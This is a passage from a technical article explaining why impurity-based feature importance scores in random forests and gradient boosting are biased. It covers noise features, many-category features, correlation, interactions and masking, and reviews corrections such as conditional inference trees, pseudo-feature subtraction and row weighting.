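Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, give the standard formula for the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), the sum of such reductions. For feature $j$ in a forest of $B$ trees,

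$$\text{MDI}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t \,\in\, S_{bj}} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t), \qquad \Delta(t) = i(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}\,i(t_L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}\,i(t_R).$$

Here $S_{bj}$ is the set of nodes that tree $b$ splits on feature $j$, $n_t$ is the number of rows in node $t$, and $n$ is the number of rows the tree trained on. The subscripts $L$ and $R$ stand for the two new nodes. The split adds 0.18 to the tree's score for home practice if the ten learners are all the training rows, but only 0.018 if they are one node in a tree trained on 100 rows.

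The reductions in a tree add up to the impurity of the first node minus the impurity remaining in the final nodes. If a tree grows until every final node is pure, its features' scores therefore add up to the full 0.50, whether or not those features would help to predict the results of new learners. For a random forest, scikit-learn divides the MDI scores by their total, so that they add up to 1, and returns them as `feature_importances_`. The scores of a forest that predicts no better than chance also add up to 1, so an analyst cannot tell from them that the model is useless.

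### Gain and split count

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but trains them one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier trees left. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting libraries, record the gain of every split, which is how much the split reduces the training loss. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* defines several importance scores, including the number of splits on a feature (called "weight") and the total and average gain of those splits.

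These scores can disagree about the same model. Suppose a boosted model of rents has 2 splits on whether the building has a lift, with a gain of 50 each, and 30 splits on the distance to the station, with a gain of 4 each.

| Score | Lift | Distance to station |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | 2 | 30 |
| Total gain | 100 | 120 |
| Average gain | 50 | 4 |

Total gain is the measure most similar to MDI. Split count counts a split that separates two flats the same as one that divides the whole city. Average gain has the opposite fault, because every minor split on distance lowers the feature's average even though the split improves the model's fit to the training data.

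The default score depends on the library and sometimes on the function.

| Software | Default score |
|---|---|
| scikit-learn forests, `feature_importances_` | MDI, scaled to add up to 1 |
| XGBoost in Python, `get_score` | Split count |
| XGBoost in Python, `feature_importances_` | Average gain |
| XGBoost in R | Share of total gain, listed with two other scores |
| LightGBM in Python, `feature_importances_` | Split count |

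MLJAR's tutorial *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* gives average gain as the default for XGBoost's `feature_importances_`, and warns that split count can favour numeric features and those with many values. LightGBM uses split count by default and offers total gain as an alternative. An analyst who compares the default `feature_importances_` from the two libraries is therefore comparing average gain with split count. In the example, average gain would rank the lift first and split count would rank the distance first, even if the two models were identical.

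Impurity scores can also change between software versions. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the library's gradient boosting models had been computing impurity with the wrong scaling by default, which sometimes produced unexpected trees. The June 2026 release fixed this.

### Features with more candidate splits find better chance fits

Because a tree algorithm keeps the best split it finds, a feature with more possible splits has more chances to fit the outcome by luck. For example, suppose the ten learners live at ten different house numbers, five odd and five even, and have ten different surnames. Neither house number nor surname affects their driving.

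| Feature | Possible splits | Chance of reducing impurity by at least 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| House number is odd or even | 1 | 21% |
| House number | 9 | 36% |
| Surname | 511 | 100% |

There are 252 equally likely ways to distribute five passes among ten learners. In 52 of them, splitting odd numbers from even ones separates passes from fails at least as well as home practice did, and in 90, some threshold on the house number does. A split on surname always does, because the algorithm can separate the five surnames of those who passed from the other five, which reduces impurity by the full 0.50.

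A numeric feature with $n$ distinct values can be split at $n-1$ thresholds. For an unordered feature with $k$ categories, the algorithm can send each category left or right, which gives $2^k$ arrangements. Half are mirror images of the other half, and one of the remaining arrangements leaves a side empty, so there are $2^{k-1}-1$ different splits. That makes 1 split for two categories, 7 for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty.

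Software rarely tries all of these. When the outcome has two classes, it can sort the categories by their share of one class and test only the $k-1$ ways to cut the sorted list, which is guaranteed to find the best split. This saves time but doesn't change the bias, because the sorting uses the outcome and the search finds the same best split.

Features with many values can also be reused for more splits. Once a tree has split the learners by whether their house number is odd or even, that odd/even feature is constant within each group and cannot split it again, but the house number itself can still split the groups many times. In the lower parts of a deep tree, where little real signal remains, most features that can still split a node have many values.

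A forest considers only a small, random group of features at each node, which adds to the problem. If the group contains only noise features (features independent of the outcome and of all other features), the algorithm still splits on the one that fits best.

### Why the gains from noise accumulate

MDI measures each split on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose it, so later data can't correct the score of a lucky split. Suppose odd and even house numbers happen to separate the ten learners 4/1 and 1/4. Predicting the majority result in each group is then right for 80% of these learners, but for only about 50% of new ones. The full 0.18 still counts towards the feature's MDI.

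Nor can a bad split cancel a lucky one, because the reduction in impurity is never negative. This is easiest to see for a numeric outcome, where impurity is the variance. A split's contribution to MDI is then

$$\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t) = \frac{n_L\, n_R}{n\, n_t}\,(\bar{y}_L - \bar{y}_R)^2,$$

where $\bar{y}_L$ and $\bar{y}_R$ are the average outcomes in the two new nodes. The contribution is zero only if the two averages are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens by chance. The same holds for two classes coded 0 and 1, where the Gini index is twice the variance.

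The formula also shows how much impurity falls when a tree splits on noise. If the outcomes are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the algorithm chose the split without looking at them, the squared difference between the two averages has an expected value of $\sigma^2(1/n_L + 1/n_R)$. Multiplying this by the fraction in front gives $\sigma^2/n$, whatever the size of the node. With 1,000 rows, each such split therefore reduces impurity by a thousandth of the noise variance on average. A tree with 10 final nodes has 9 splits and removes 0.9% of the variance, while a tree with one row in each final node has 999 splits and removes nearly all of it. A real algorithm picks the best split it can find, so impurity falls even faster.

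More data does not solve this if the trees keep growing until their final nodes are pure. If the features can explain only 30% of the variance in rents, a fully grown regression tree still distributes 100% among them. The other 70% goes to whichever features the tree happened to split on, which tend to be those with many values.

MDI accurately measures how much each feature helped the trees fit their training rows. Most people read it as a measure of how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome beyond those rows, and it is biased only for that purpose.

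### An experiment with five uninformative features

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect in simulated data. Each data set had 120 rows, an outcome with two equally likely classes, and five features. One feature was continuous and normally distributed, and the other four were unordered categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 possible values. In the null case, all five were independent of the outcome, so a fair score should be similar for all five. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times using randomForest, the standard R package for Breiman's method.

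The average Gini importance, another name for MDI, was much higher for the continuous feature and for features with many categories. Split counts favoured the same features, though less strongly.

Permutation importance, by contrast, averaged close to zero for all five features, as it should, because a split on noise is as likely to hurt as to help on out-of-bag rows. But the scores varied more from run to run for some features than for others, and most for the one with 20 categories. Strobl and colleagues explain that the trees use such a feature more often and nearer the top, so shuffling it changes the predictions for more rows. An analyst has only one data set, in which a feature with 20 categories can easily get a high or strongly negative score by chance.

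They also ran a version in which the two-category feature affected the outcome. In the strongest setting, the probability of the positive class was 30% for one category and 70% for the other. The feature's average Gini importance was barely higher than when it had no effect, and the continuous and many-category features still ranked above it. They identified the right feature more often with permutation importance, to a degree that depended on the strength of the effect.

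| Probability of the positive class in the two categories | Runs in which permutation importance ranked the feature first | Forest's error on new data | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 48.2% | 40% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 45.1% | 35% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 40.3% | 30% |

With five features, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so permutation importance was no better than guessing when the effect was weakest. The bias also harms predictions. Only the two-category feature mattered, and using it alone would have given the lowest possible error. The forest kept splitting on the other features, and even with the strongest effect its error was about 10 percentage points above that minimum.

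The simulation was a hard test, with few rows and a single two-category feature to pick out from four noise features. The bias mattered less in the real data that Strobl and colleagues analysed, which recorded whether the cell had edited each of 876 sites in a plant's genetic material. Of the 43 features, 41 had four categories and two were continuous. An earlier study had ranked the features by Gini importance, and permutation importance gave largely the same results.

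The preference for features with many values disappears if all features are continuous, as in most studies of gene activity, or if all have the same number of categories. Noise features still get positive MDI in such data. The bias is a greater risk in data that mix feature types, as surveys commonly do. Survey designers usually choose how many answers a question has, so recording occupation in 20 categories instead of 4 can raise its score without adding any information about the outcome.

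### The part played by bootstrap sampling

Strobl and colleagues traced part of the bias to bootstrap sampling, in which each tree trains on rows drawn with replacement, as in Breiman's forests. They also grew forests from a different kind of tree, which chooses features by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. These trees did not favour features with many categories when trained on the original data, but they did when trained on bootstrap samples. The preference disappeared when each tree trained on a random 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement.

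To explain this, the researchers used the chi-squared test to check each categorical feature for association with the outcome, in data where none existed. In the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In bootstrap samples of the same data, they shifted towards zero, so the features looked associated with the outcome. The shift was larger for features with more categories.

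Even when a feature is unrelated to the outcome, the original sample deviates a little from independence by chance, and drawing rows from it with replacement adds a second deviation of about the same size. In large samples, this doubles the average chi-squared statistic. At the usual 5% threshold, a binary noise feature then appears associated with a two-class outcome in about 17% of bootstrap samples, and one with 20 categories in about 72%. Collecting more rows does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the original and the second deviation stays as large as the first.

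In ordinary random forests, however, bootstrap sampling is a minor cause of this bias. Strobl and colleagues found that sampling without replacement made little difference in these forests, because the advantage of having more candidate splits was much stronger than the effect of bootstrapping.

### Deep trees and small final nodes

Li and colleagues derived a limit on how much importance noise features can collect. Let $G_0$ be the sum of the MDI scores of all noise features in one tree. If the tree has depth at most $d$ and at least $m$ rows in every final node, and the data have $n$ rows and $p$ features, then the largest $G_0$ that any such tree could have is, on average over data sets, at most

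$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on these four numbers.

The proof relies on counting the groups of rows that a tree could form. Each node is a box in feature space defined by at most $d$ splits, and at most $(np)^d$ such boxes contain different sets of rows. In a box with $m$ rows, the square of the average noise has expectation $\sigma^2/m$. A tree that searches many boxes can find one where the noise is unusually large, and the largest squared average among $N$ boxes grows roughly in proportion to $\log N$. Setting $N = (np)^d$ gives $\log N = d\log(np)$, which yields the bound.

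The result assumes that the noise features are continuous and independent of each other and of the relevant features. It also assumes that each tree trains on independent rows, which excludes bootstrap samples. Correlated features raise the separate problem of how to divide credit among them. Li and colleagues also proved that when no feature matters and $m$ is large enough, some tree gives noise features an expected importance of at least $\log(p)/(Cm)$. This lower limit shows that the dependence on the size of the final nodes does not come from a loose proof.

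For example, a balanced tree with 1,024 rows has a depth of 10 if each final node contains one row, and a depth of 5 if each contains 32. The bound for the shallower tree is 64 times lower, because the depth halves and the minimum node size rises 32-fold. The actual bias need not fall by as much, since the bound is uninformative for fully grown trees, whose noise importance can never exceed the variance of the outcome. If the splits are chosen without looking at the outcomes, the shallower tree would absorb about 3% of the noise variance instead of nearly all of it, because it has 31 splits instead of 1,023.

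The number of features enters the bound only through its logarithm, so going from 100 noise features to 10,000 increases their total importance far less than a hundredfold. For categorical features with a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ becomes $\log p$, so the bound no longer grows with the number of rows. This is because extra rows add new thresholds for numeric features but don't add new categories.

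Users of random forests normally grow deep trees, because averaging removes much of the error that such trees make individually, but these findings imply that deep trees make MDI less reliable. Li and colleagues suggest growing shallower trees or computing the score only from the upper nodes, with at least about $\sqrt{n}$ rows in each. This also lowers the scores of relevant features, since MDI can only rise as a tree grows, but in their simulations those scores fell much more slowly than the scores of noise features. The constant $C$ is unknown, so an analyst cannot use the bound to calculate how much to subtract from a score. Other corrections estimate the noise from the data.

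### Random columns in the Titanic data

The official scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* shows the bias. It trains a random forest to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic from features such as sex, ticket class, age and fare. The example adds two columns of random numbers to these features, one with a different value for every passenger and the other with only three possible values.

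The forest classified every training row correctly, but only 81.4% of the test rows. The numeric features had the highest MDI scores, and the random column with a different value for every passenger was among the most important features. The random column with three values scored much lower, but still above zero. The developers attribute the gap between the two random columns to their different numbers of values. They say both columns score above zero because MDI is computed from training data.

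Permutation importance on the test rows gave both random columns scores close to zero and put sex and ticket class first. On the training rows, permutation importance also ranked the random columns much higher. Since permutation importance does not use impurity, this indicates that the forest had relied on the random columns to memorize its training rows, and any score computed on those rows will reflect that.

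The developers then required at least 20 training rows in each final node. Accuracy fell to 81.0% on the training rows and rose slightly to 83.2% on the test rows, although one split into training and test rows is not enough to show that the restriction improved the predictions. The permutation scores of both random columns fell on both the training and test rows, and the conclusions about the real features did not change. The example does not include MDI scores for this forest, but Li and colleagues' bound suggests that the random columns' MDI scores would fall too.

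Adding a random column is an easy check that works for any data set. If a real feature scores no higher than the random column, its score is not evidence that it matters. The random column should have about as many distinct values as the feature, because a random column with only three values would score far too low to be a fair comparison for age or fare.

### Categorical features in newer software

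The number of candidate splits also depends on how the software handles categories. Scikit-learn's forests have so far required analysts to convert categories to numbers first. If an analyst codes a city's 20 districts as 0 to 19, a tree can only split the codes at a threshold, which gives 19 candidates. If she instead makes a yes-or-no column for each district, each column has one candidate, and the importance of the district is spread across 20 scores.

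Version 1.10 of scikit-learn, which is still in development, adds splits that can put any set of categories on either side. Random forests support these splits for outcomes with two classes and for single numeric outcomes, with up to 255 categories per feature. The option is off by default. From version 1.13, forests will by default treat columns labelled categorical in the data table as categorical.

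The other libraries already do this. LightGBM automatically recognizes unordered categorical columns in pandas tables. XGBoost has supported categorical features by default since version 3.3.0 (June 17, 2026), according to its release notes.

Such splits can improve predictions, because districts with similar rents may not have neighbouring codes. Allowing them also raises the number of possible splits for the 20 districts from 19 to 524,287. With more splits to choose from, the best split on a district column unrelated to the outcome will fit better by chance than before, and the column's MDI should rise. When scikit-learn's default changes, an analyst who reruns an old script on a labelled table may see categorical features move up the ranking even though the data are the same.

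## How tree scores divide credit among correlated and interacting features

With more rows and large final nodes, noise features lose most of the importance they pick up by chance. But a tree still credits each reduction in impurity only to the feature it splits on. If two features share information, or affect the outcome only in combination, their scores therefore depend on which one the tree uses first, even with unlimited data.

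### When the order of splits does not matter

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that each feature's MDI score is the variance of its own effect when the features are independent and their effects on a numeric outcome add up. In that case, every tree gives the same scores.

For example, suppose the outcome rises steadily by $\alpha$ as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and all values of the feature are equally common. The best split is at the midpoint. The average outcomes on the two sides differ by $\alpha/2$, so the split removes $\alpha^2/16$ of the variance. Splitting both halves at their own midpoints removes a quarter as much, and so on:

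$$\frac{\alpha^2}{16}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots\right)=\frac{\alpha^2}{12}.$$

Here, a feature's MDI equals the variance of its effect, and splits on other features don't change it. If all effects are linear, MDI and permutation importance both rank the features in the same order as their squared standardized coefficients, though the permutation scores are twice as large as MDI. Unlike a coefficient, MDI stays the same if the analyst replaces a feature with its logarithm, because the rows keep their order.

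The result does not hold for fully grown trees, whose scores also absorb noise. Scornet advises against ever using them to measure importance.

### Interactions favour the later split

The area of a rectangular garden is its length times its width. Suppose both vary evenly and independently between 0 and 20 metres. A tree that predicts the area can split on either first, since they are interchangeable. If it splits on length at 10 metres, the shorter gardens average 50 square metres and the longer ones 150, and the split reduces the variance by 2,500.

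The tree then splits both groups by width. Among short gardens, the averages are 25 and 75, and the split removes 625 of the variance. Among long ones, the averages are 75 and 225, and the split removes 5,625. Averaged over the two groups, the splits remove 3,125 of the overall variance. Width gets more credit than length only because the tree used it later. Scornet studied products of this kind and proved that two valid trees can give the same feature different scores however deep they grow. In the garden example, a feature's score differs by 625 depending on whether the tree uses it first or second.

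Exclusive-or, an outcome that is 1 only when two fair coins differ, is a more extreme case. Half of the outcomes are 1, so the Gini index is 0.5. Splitting on either coin first leaves two evenly mixed nodes, so the gain is 0. Splitting those nodes on the other coin makes every node pure, so the gain is the full 0.5. A single tree therefore gives the first coin a score of 0 and the second 0.5, although they play identical roles. If each coin comes first in half of a forest's trees, both coins' scores average 0.25.

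A tree may also fail to find the interaction. An algorithm that stops when no split reduces impurity would never split on the first coin. One that continues will split first on any other feature with even a tiny gain, so it may run out of rows before it splits on both coins.

### A score can fall when the model relies on the feature more

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that the order of splits can make a feature's gain move in the wrong direction. They compared two small trees that predict a patient's risk score. Model A predicts 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to Model A's prediction for every patient with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the outcomes match the predictions exactly.

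| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough has a larger effect in model B than in model A, but its gain falls from 800 to 625, below fever's. Model A's tree splits on fever first, so cough gets the credit for the interaction. In model B, cough is the better first split, so fever gets that credit. The two symptoms are equally good first splits in model A. If its tree had split on cough first, cough's gain would have risen from 400 in model A to 625 in model B.

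Gain therefore fails consistency, one of the three requirements that Shapley values satisfy. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) had already explained that this happens because gain is similar to adding the features in a single order, the one along the tree's path. SHAP averages over all orders, so if a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every order, the average cannot fall.

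This guarantee holds if the software correctly computes the model's average prediction when some features are missing. The 2018 algorithm, path-dependent TreeSHAP, only estimates these averages. Its estimates are exact for fever and cough, which are independent in the example, but in general its scores can depend on how the tree is built.

### Trees with random splits give Shapley values

A forest can also average over orders by choosing its splits at random. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, analysed trees that pick a random feature at each node, from those not yet used on the path, and create one branch for each of its values. The trees grow until every path has used every feature. With unlimited rows and trees, the MDI of feature $j$ among $p$ features is

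$$\text{MDI}_j=\sum_{B}\frac{|B|!\,(p-|B|-1)!}{p!}\; I(X_j;Y\mid B),$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $B$ of the other features. The conditional mutual information $I(X_j;Y\mid B)$ is the average amount by which learning feature $j$ reduces the outcome's entropy when the features in $B$ are already known. The fraction is the probability that a path uses exactly the features in $B$ before it reaches feature $j$.

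Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, pointed out that this is the formula for the Shapley value. Here it divides the information that the features give about the outcome. Each path takes the features in a random order, so averaging over paths is the same as averaging over orders.

Under these conditions, a feature scores zero only if it adds no information about the outcome, no matter which other features are known. Adding features like this to the data doesn't change the other scores. Both coins get positive scores, as does a suppressor such as the berry trader's bowl, so a feature can have a positive score without being associated with the outcome on its own.

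Louppe showed that the formula also works for the Gini index and the variance. When variance is the impurity measure, MDI divides the variance explained by the best possible predictor among the features. This is similar to LMG, but the predictor need not be linear. For the fever and cough data, random trees would give cough a score of 600 in model A and 825 in model B, so the inconsistency disappears.

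Real forests seldom meet these conditions. Standard software splits each node in two, which Sutera and colleagues note changes what MDI estimates. A complete tree on 20 yes-or-no features would have more than a million final nodes, and most data sets have far too few rows to grow one. Louppe showed that if the trees stop at depth $q$, the score includes only the terms in which at most $q-1$ other features are known. Trees with a single split would therefore give both coins a score of zero.

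### Near-copies and masking

An ordinary forest splits each node on the best of several candidate features, so a slightly better feature can receive all the credit while a near-copy of it receives none. Louppe calls this effect masking.

For example, suppose a museum admits its members free, and half of its visitors are members. A forest predicts free entry from the membership register, which is always right, and from a survey question about membership, which 1% of visitors answer wrongly. Splitting on the survey answer alone reduces the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.02. If a tree splits on the register first, the register gets credit for the full reduction of 0.50 and the survey gets none. If it splits on the survey first, the survey gets 0.48 and the register gets the remaining 0.02.

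| Forest | Register | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate at each node | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Two candidates, no other features | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two candidates, one noise feature added | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Two candidates, eight noise features added | 0.28 | 0.22 |

If a tree considers one randomly chosen feature at each split, it splits first on the register half of the time and on the survey the other half. If it considers two and there are no other features, it always splits first on the register. If the analyst adds a noise feature, such as the last digit of the visitor's phone number, that feature sometimes replaces the register as a candidate, and the tree splits on the survey instead. This raises the survey's score from 0 to 0.16, even though its relation to the outcome hasn't changed.

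A score of zero in an ordinary forest is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. But according to Sutera and colleagues, with unlimited data and fully grown trees, masking cannot reduce a feature's score to zero if the feature has information about the target that the other features together lack.

Masking also makes scores within one ranking hard to compare. Louppe explains that the best features move to the top of the trees and the others to the bottom. The best features are therefore scored on the information they give alone or with a few other strong features, while the weakest get credit only for what they add once nearly everything else is known. The ranking thus mixes something close to marginal association for strong features with conditional association for weak ones.

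Exact copies of a feature tie at every split, so each gets half of their joint credit on average if the software breaks ties at random. Within a single tree, the copy chosen first can still receive all the credit.

The 1984 book that introduced this kind of tree dealt with masking differently. At each node, its importance score also credited each other feature with the impurity reduction from its surrogate split, the split on that feature that best imitates the one the tree made. The survey would then get almost as much credit as the register. Breiman dropped surrogates for forests and relied on random candidates instead. Louppe also observes that a score summed over all nodes this way would depend on the size of the tree, and therefore on how many irrelevant features the data contain.

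Considering only one candidate feature at each node would remove masking, but Louppe, Sutera and their colleagues do not recommend it for every data set. When rows are limited, a forest cannot measure what every feature adds to every subset of the others, so it makes sense to use the available splits on the features that look most promising, even if this biases the scores.

Switching from MDI to SHAP does not remove masking either. Sutera and colleagues trained forests to recognize the digits on a seven-segment display, such as those on old calculators, from which segments were lit. As they raised the number of candidates per node, a few segments gained importance at the expense of the others. The same happened with average absolute TreeSHAP values and with SAGE, a model-agnostic method that divides the reduction in a model's error by Shapley values. All these scores describe a forest that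 has learned to rely on the favoured segments. (Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that SHAP values computed on training rows have a further bias.)

The two kinds of score can be very similar. Sutera and colleagues defined a local version of MDI, which adds up the changes in impurity along a single row's path through a tree. They compared it with TreeSHAP on six data sets, using forests with one candidate feature per node. The average correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.88 for images of handwritten digits to 1.00 for the seven-segment display.

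### Correlated features with separate effects

Correlation also affects scores when each feature has its own effect on the outcome. Suppose distance, ascent and pack weight each add between zero and one hour to the time a walk takes. Distance and ascent are either both in the lower half of their ranges or both in the upper half, but are otherwise unrelated, which gives them a correlation of 0.75. Pack weight is independent of both. Scornet's formulas for this case give the following scores.

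| | Distance | Ascent | Pack weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on distance first | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Tree that splits on ascent first | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.083 |
| Average of the two | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.083 |

The three features have equal effects, but one tree can give distance a score 13 times as high as ascent's. The first split on distance also separates flat walks from steep ones, so distance gets credit for both effects. The scores for distance and ascent add up to 0.292 in either tree, and the trees differ only in how they divide that total. Scornet therefore recommends averaging over many shallow trees.

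Averaging treats distance and ascent equally, but both still score higher than pack weight. This is not an error if the aim is to explain variance, because two effects that rise together spread the outcome more than two independent ones. Pack weight would need more than twice the effect of either distance or ascent for a tree to split on it first. If distance and ascent had opposite effects, they would partly cancel, and their combined score would fall to 0.042, half that of pack weight.

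A feature with no effect of its own can rank first. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated 1,000 rows in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, with an outcome equal to the sum of two features plus noise. Three other features were proxies with no effect, each having a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. The two causes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the forest's MDI was higher for all three proxies than for either cause.

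This happens because each proxy has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, while each cause has a correlation of 0.75. A proxy correlates more strongly with the sum of the causes than either cause does. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between the causes to 0.8, the correlation with the outcome rose to 0.84 for each cause and fell to 0.75 for each proxy, and the causes ranked first.

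### Weighting rows to remove the correlation

Fröhlich and colleagues try to prevent this while the forest is growing. Before they evaluate a split on a feature, they weight the rows in the node so that the feature is unrelated to the others. The weight of a row is

$$w=\frac{P(x_j)}{P(x_j\mid x_{-j})},$$

where $x_j$ is the row's value of the feature and $x_{-j}$ are its values of all the others. Rows with unusual combinations of values get more weight.

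In one of their examples, two yes-or-no features agree in 80% of rows, and the outcome depends only on the first. The average outcome is 0.8 when the second feature is "yes" and 0.2 when it is "no", so a split on it looks useful. The formula gives a weight of 0.625 to rows where the features agree and 2.5 to rows where they differ. All four combinations then count equally, so the average outcome is 0.5 on both sides of the split, and splitting on the second feature brings no improvement.

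The weights make the estimates noisier because a few rows have large weights. In this example, 100 weighted rows give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones, an effective share of 64%. Stronger correlation lowers this share, so the method has a setting for the minimum acceptable share. A low minimum removes more of the correlation but makes predictions less accurate.

In their main simulations, Fröhlich and colleagues set this share to 25%. Some of the outcomes depended on two causes with a correlation of 0.4, and a proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with each cause. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the importance scores separated the causes from all other features. The area is 1 if both causes rank above everything else, and 0.417 if the proxy ranks first, followed by the causes. The results below are averages over 250 repetitions with 100 features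 and little noise.

| Outcome and features | 500 rows: ordinary forest | 500 rows: weighted forest | 5,000 rows: ordinary forest | 5,000 rows: weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the causes, continuous | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Sum of the causes, three values each | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Both causes above a threshold, continuous | 0.629 | 0.959 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
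| Both causes above a threshold, three values each | 0.571 | 0.797 | 0.702 | 1.000 |

For the sum of the causes, ten times as many rows did not help the ordinary forest at all. The weighted forest improved with more data, but it still often ranked the proxy too high when the features were continuous. When the causes were not correlated with each other, both forests identified them almost perfectly. The two forests predicted new data from the same population about equally well, with $R^2$ differing by at most 0.018.

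To estimate the weights for continuous features, Fröhlich and colleagues assumed linear relationships and normally distributed errors. Their simulated data met these assumptions, which favoured the method, but real features may be related in more complicated ways. The method also chooses which correlations to remove partly by the MDI scores of an ordinary forest, so it may miss a cause that scores too low in that forest. And because it changes how the trees grow, it cannot correct the scores of a forest already in use.

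Unlike ordinary MDI, the weighted score measures how the average outcome changes with one feature when that feature is made independent of the others, so a suppressor can get credit. Exclusive-or remains a problem because the two coins are already independent, so weighting changes nothing and the first split on either coin still has zero gain.

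## Corrections to impurity scores and how well they work

Fröhlich and colleagues weight rows to address correlation between features. Most other corrections target the importance that noise features gain by chance. To correct for it, an analyst can grow the trees differently, subtract an estimate of the score a noise feature would get, or score each split on rows the tree did not train on.

### Choosing the feature before the cut point

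An ordinary tree picks the feature and the cut point in a single search, which favours features with many possible cuts. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, describe several algorithms that separate the two steps. QUEST, from 1997, first tests each feature for association with the outcome, using an F-test for ordered features and a chi-squared test for categorical ones, then looks for a cut point only in the feature it has chosen. Conditional inference trees, which Torsten Hothorn and colleagues introduced in 2006, do the same with permutation tests and stop splitting when no feature passes the test. A conditional inference forest combines many such trees.

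In the earlier example of ten learners, five of whom passed their driving test, an ordinary tree would split by surname, because this reduces the Gini index by the full 0.50, while splitting by home practice reduces it by 0.18. A permutation test shuffles the results among the learners and counts how often the association is at least as strong as in the real data. This happens in 21% of the shuffles for home practice (p = 0.21) and in all of them for surname (p = 1). A conditional inference tree therefore prefers home practice, but at the usual threshold of 0.05 it would not split at all, which is sensible with ten rows.

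The forest has to draw each tree's rows without replacement, because bootstrap samples would bring back the bias toward features with many categories. The usual importance score for these forests is permutation importance. Honest trees, another alternative, choose the splits on one part of the data and calculate the node averages on the rest, which leaves fewer rows for each step. Like row weighting, these methods cannot correct an existing forest.

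### Subtracting a noise baseline

In 2008 Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto proposed adding a shuffled copy of every feature to the data. The copy, or pseudo-feature, has the same values as the original and therefore as many possible splits, but no relation to the outcome. Its MDI estimates how much the original would score by chance, and subtracting it from the original's MDI gives the corrected score. For example, a district column might score 0.12 and its copy 0.10, while a lift column scores 0.05 and its copy 0.01. The corrected scores are then 0.02 for the district and 0.04 for the lift, which reverses their ranking.

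The copies double the number of features, and the analyst has to repeat the shuffling to get a steady estimate. In 2018, Stefano Nembrini and colleagues published a faster version that stores no copies. When a pseudo-feature is a candidate at a node, the software looks up the original feature's values through a shuffled list of row numbers and subtracts any gain from the original's score. According to Loecher, this takes almost no longer than growing an ordinary forest. The R package ranger offers the method under the name `impurity_corrected`. On average, half of the candidates at each node are now noise, so the trees predict less well, and ranger's advice is to grow a separate forest for predictions.

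A noise feature is about as likely to score below its copy as above it. The analyst can therefore use the negative scores in a ranking to estimate how large a positive score can arise by chance, which is a rough significance test without extra computation.

André Altmann and colleagues suggested in 2010 that analysts shuffle the outcome but not the features. The analyst grows perhaps a hundred forests, each on a new shuffle, and records every feature's score. A feature's p-value is the share of its shuffled-outcome scores that are at least as high as its score with the real outcome. A surname column scores high with real and shuffled outcomes alike, so its p-value is large. Shuffling only the outcome preserves the correlations among features, which shuffling each feature separately would break.

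This method requires fitting many forests, and its p-values, like t-statistics, depend on the number of rows as well as the size of an effect. For fully grown trees, the baseline from shuffled rents can also be too high. If the features explain 30% of the variance in rents, splits that fit noise account for the other 70% in the real forest, but for all of it in the shuffled forests. Noise features therefore score higher in the shuffled forests, and a weak but relevant feature may not score above this baseline.

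### MDI as a covariance

A more direct remedy is to test each split on data not used to choose it. Li and colleagues rewrote MDI to make this possible. As a row moves down a tree, its provisional prediction is the average outcome of the node it has reached. Each split changes this prediction from $\bar y_t$ to $\bar y_L$ or $\bar y_R$. Feature $j$'s contribution to the row's prediction, $f_j(x)$, is the sum of the changes at all splits on that feature along the row's path.

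Multiply each training row's contribution by its outcome and average over all $n$ rows. For a single split, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[n_L(\bar y_L-\bar y_t)\,\bar y_L+n_R(\bar y_R-\bar y_t)\,\bar y_R\Big]=\frac{1}{n}\Big[n_L\bar y_L^2+n_R\bar y_R^2-n_t\bar y_t^2\Big],$$

because $n_L\bar y_L+n_R\bar y_R=n_t\bar y_t$. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the right-hand side is exactly the split's reduction in variance, weighted by node size. Adding up all splits on the feature gives

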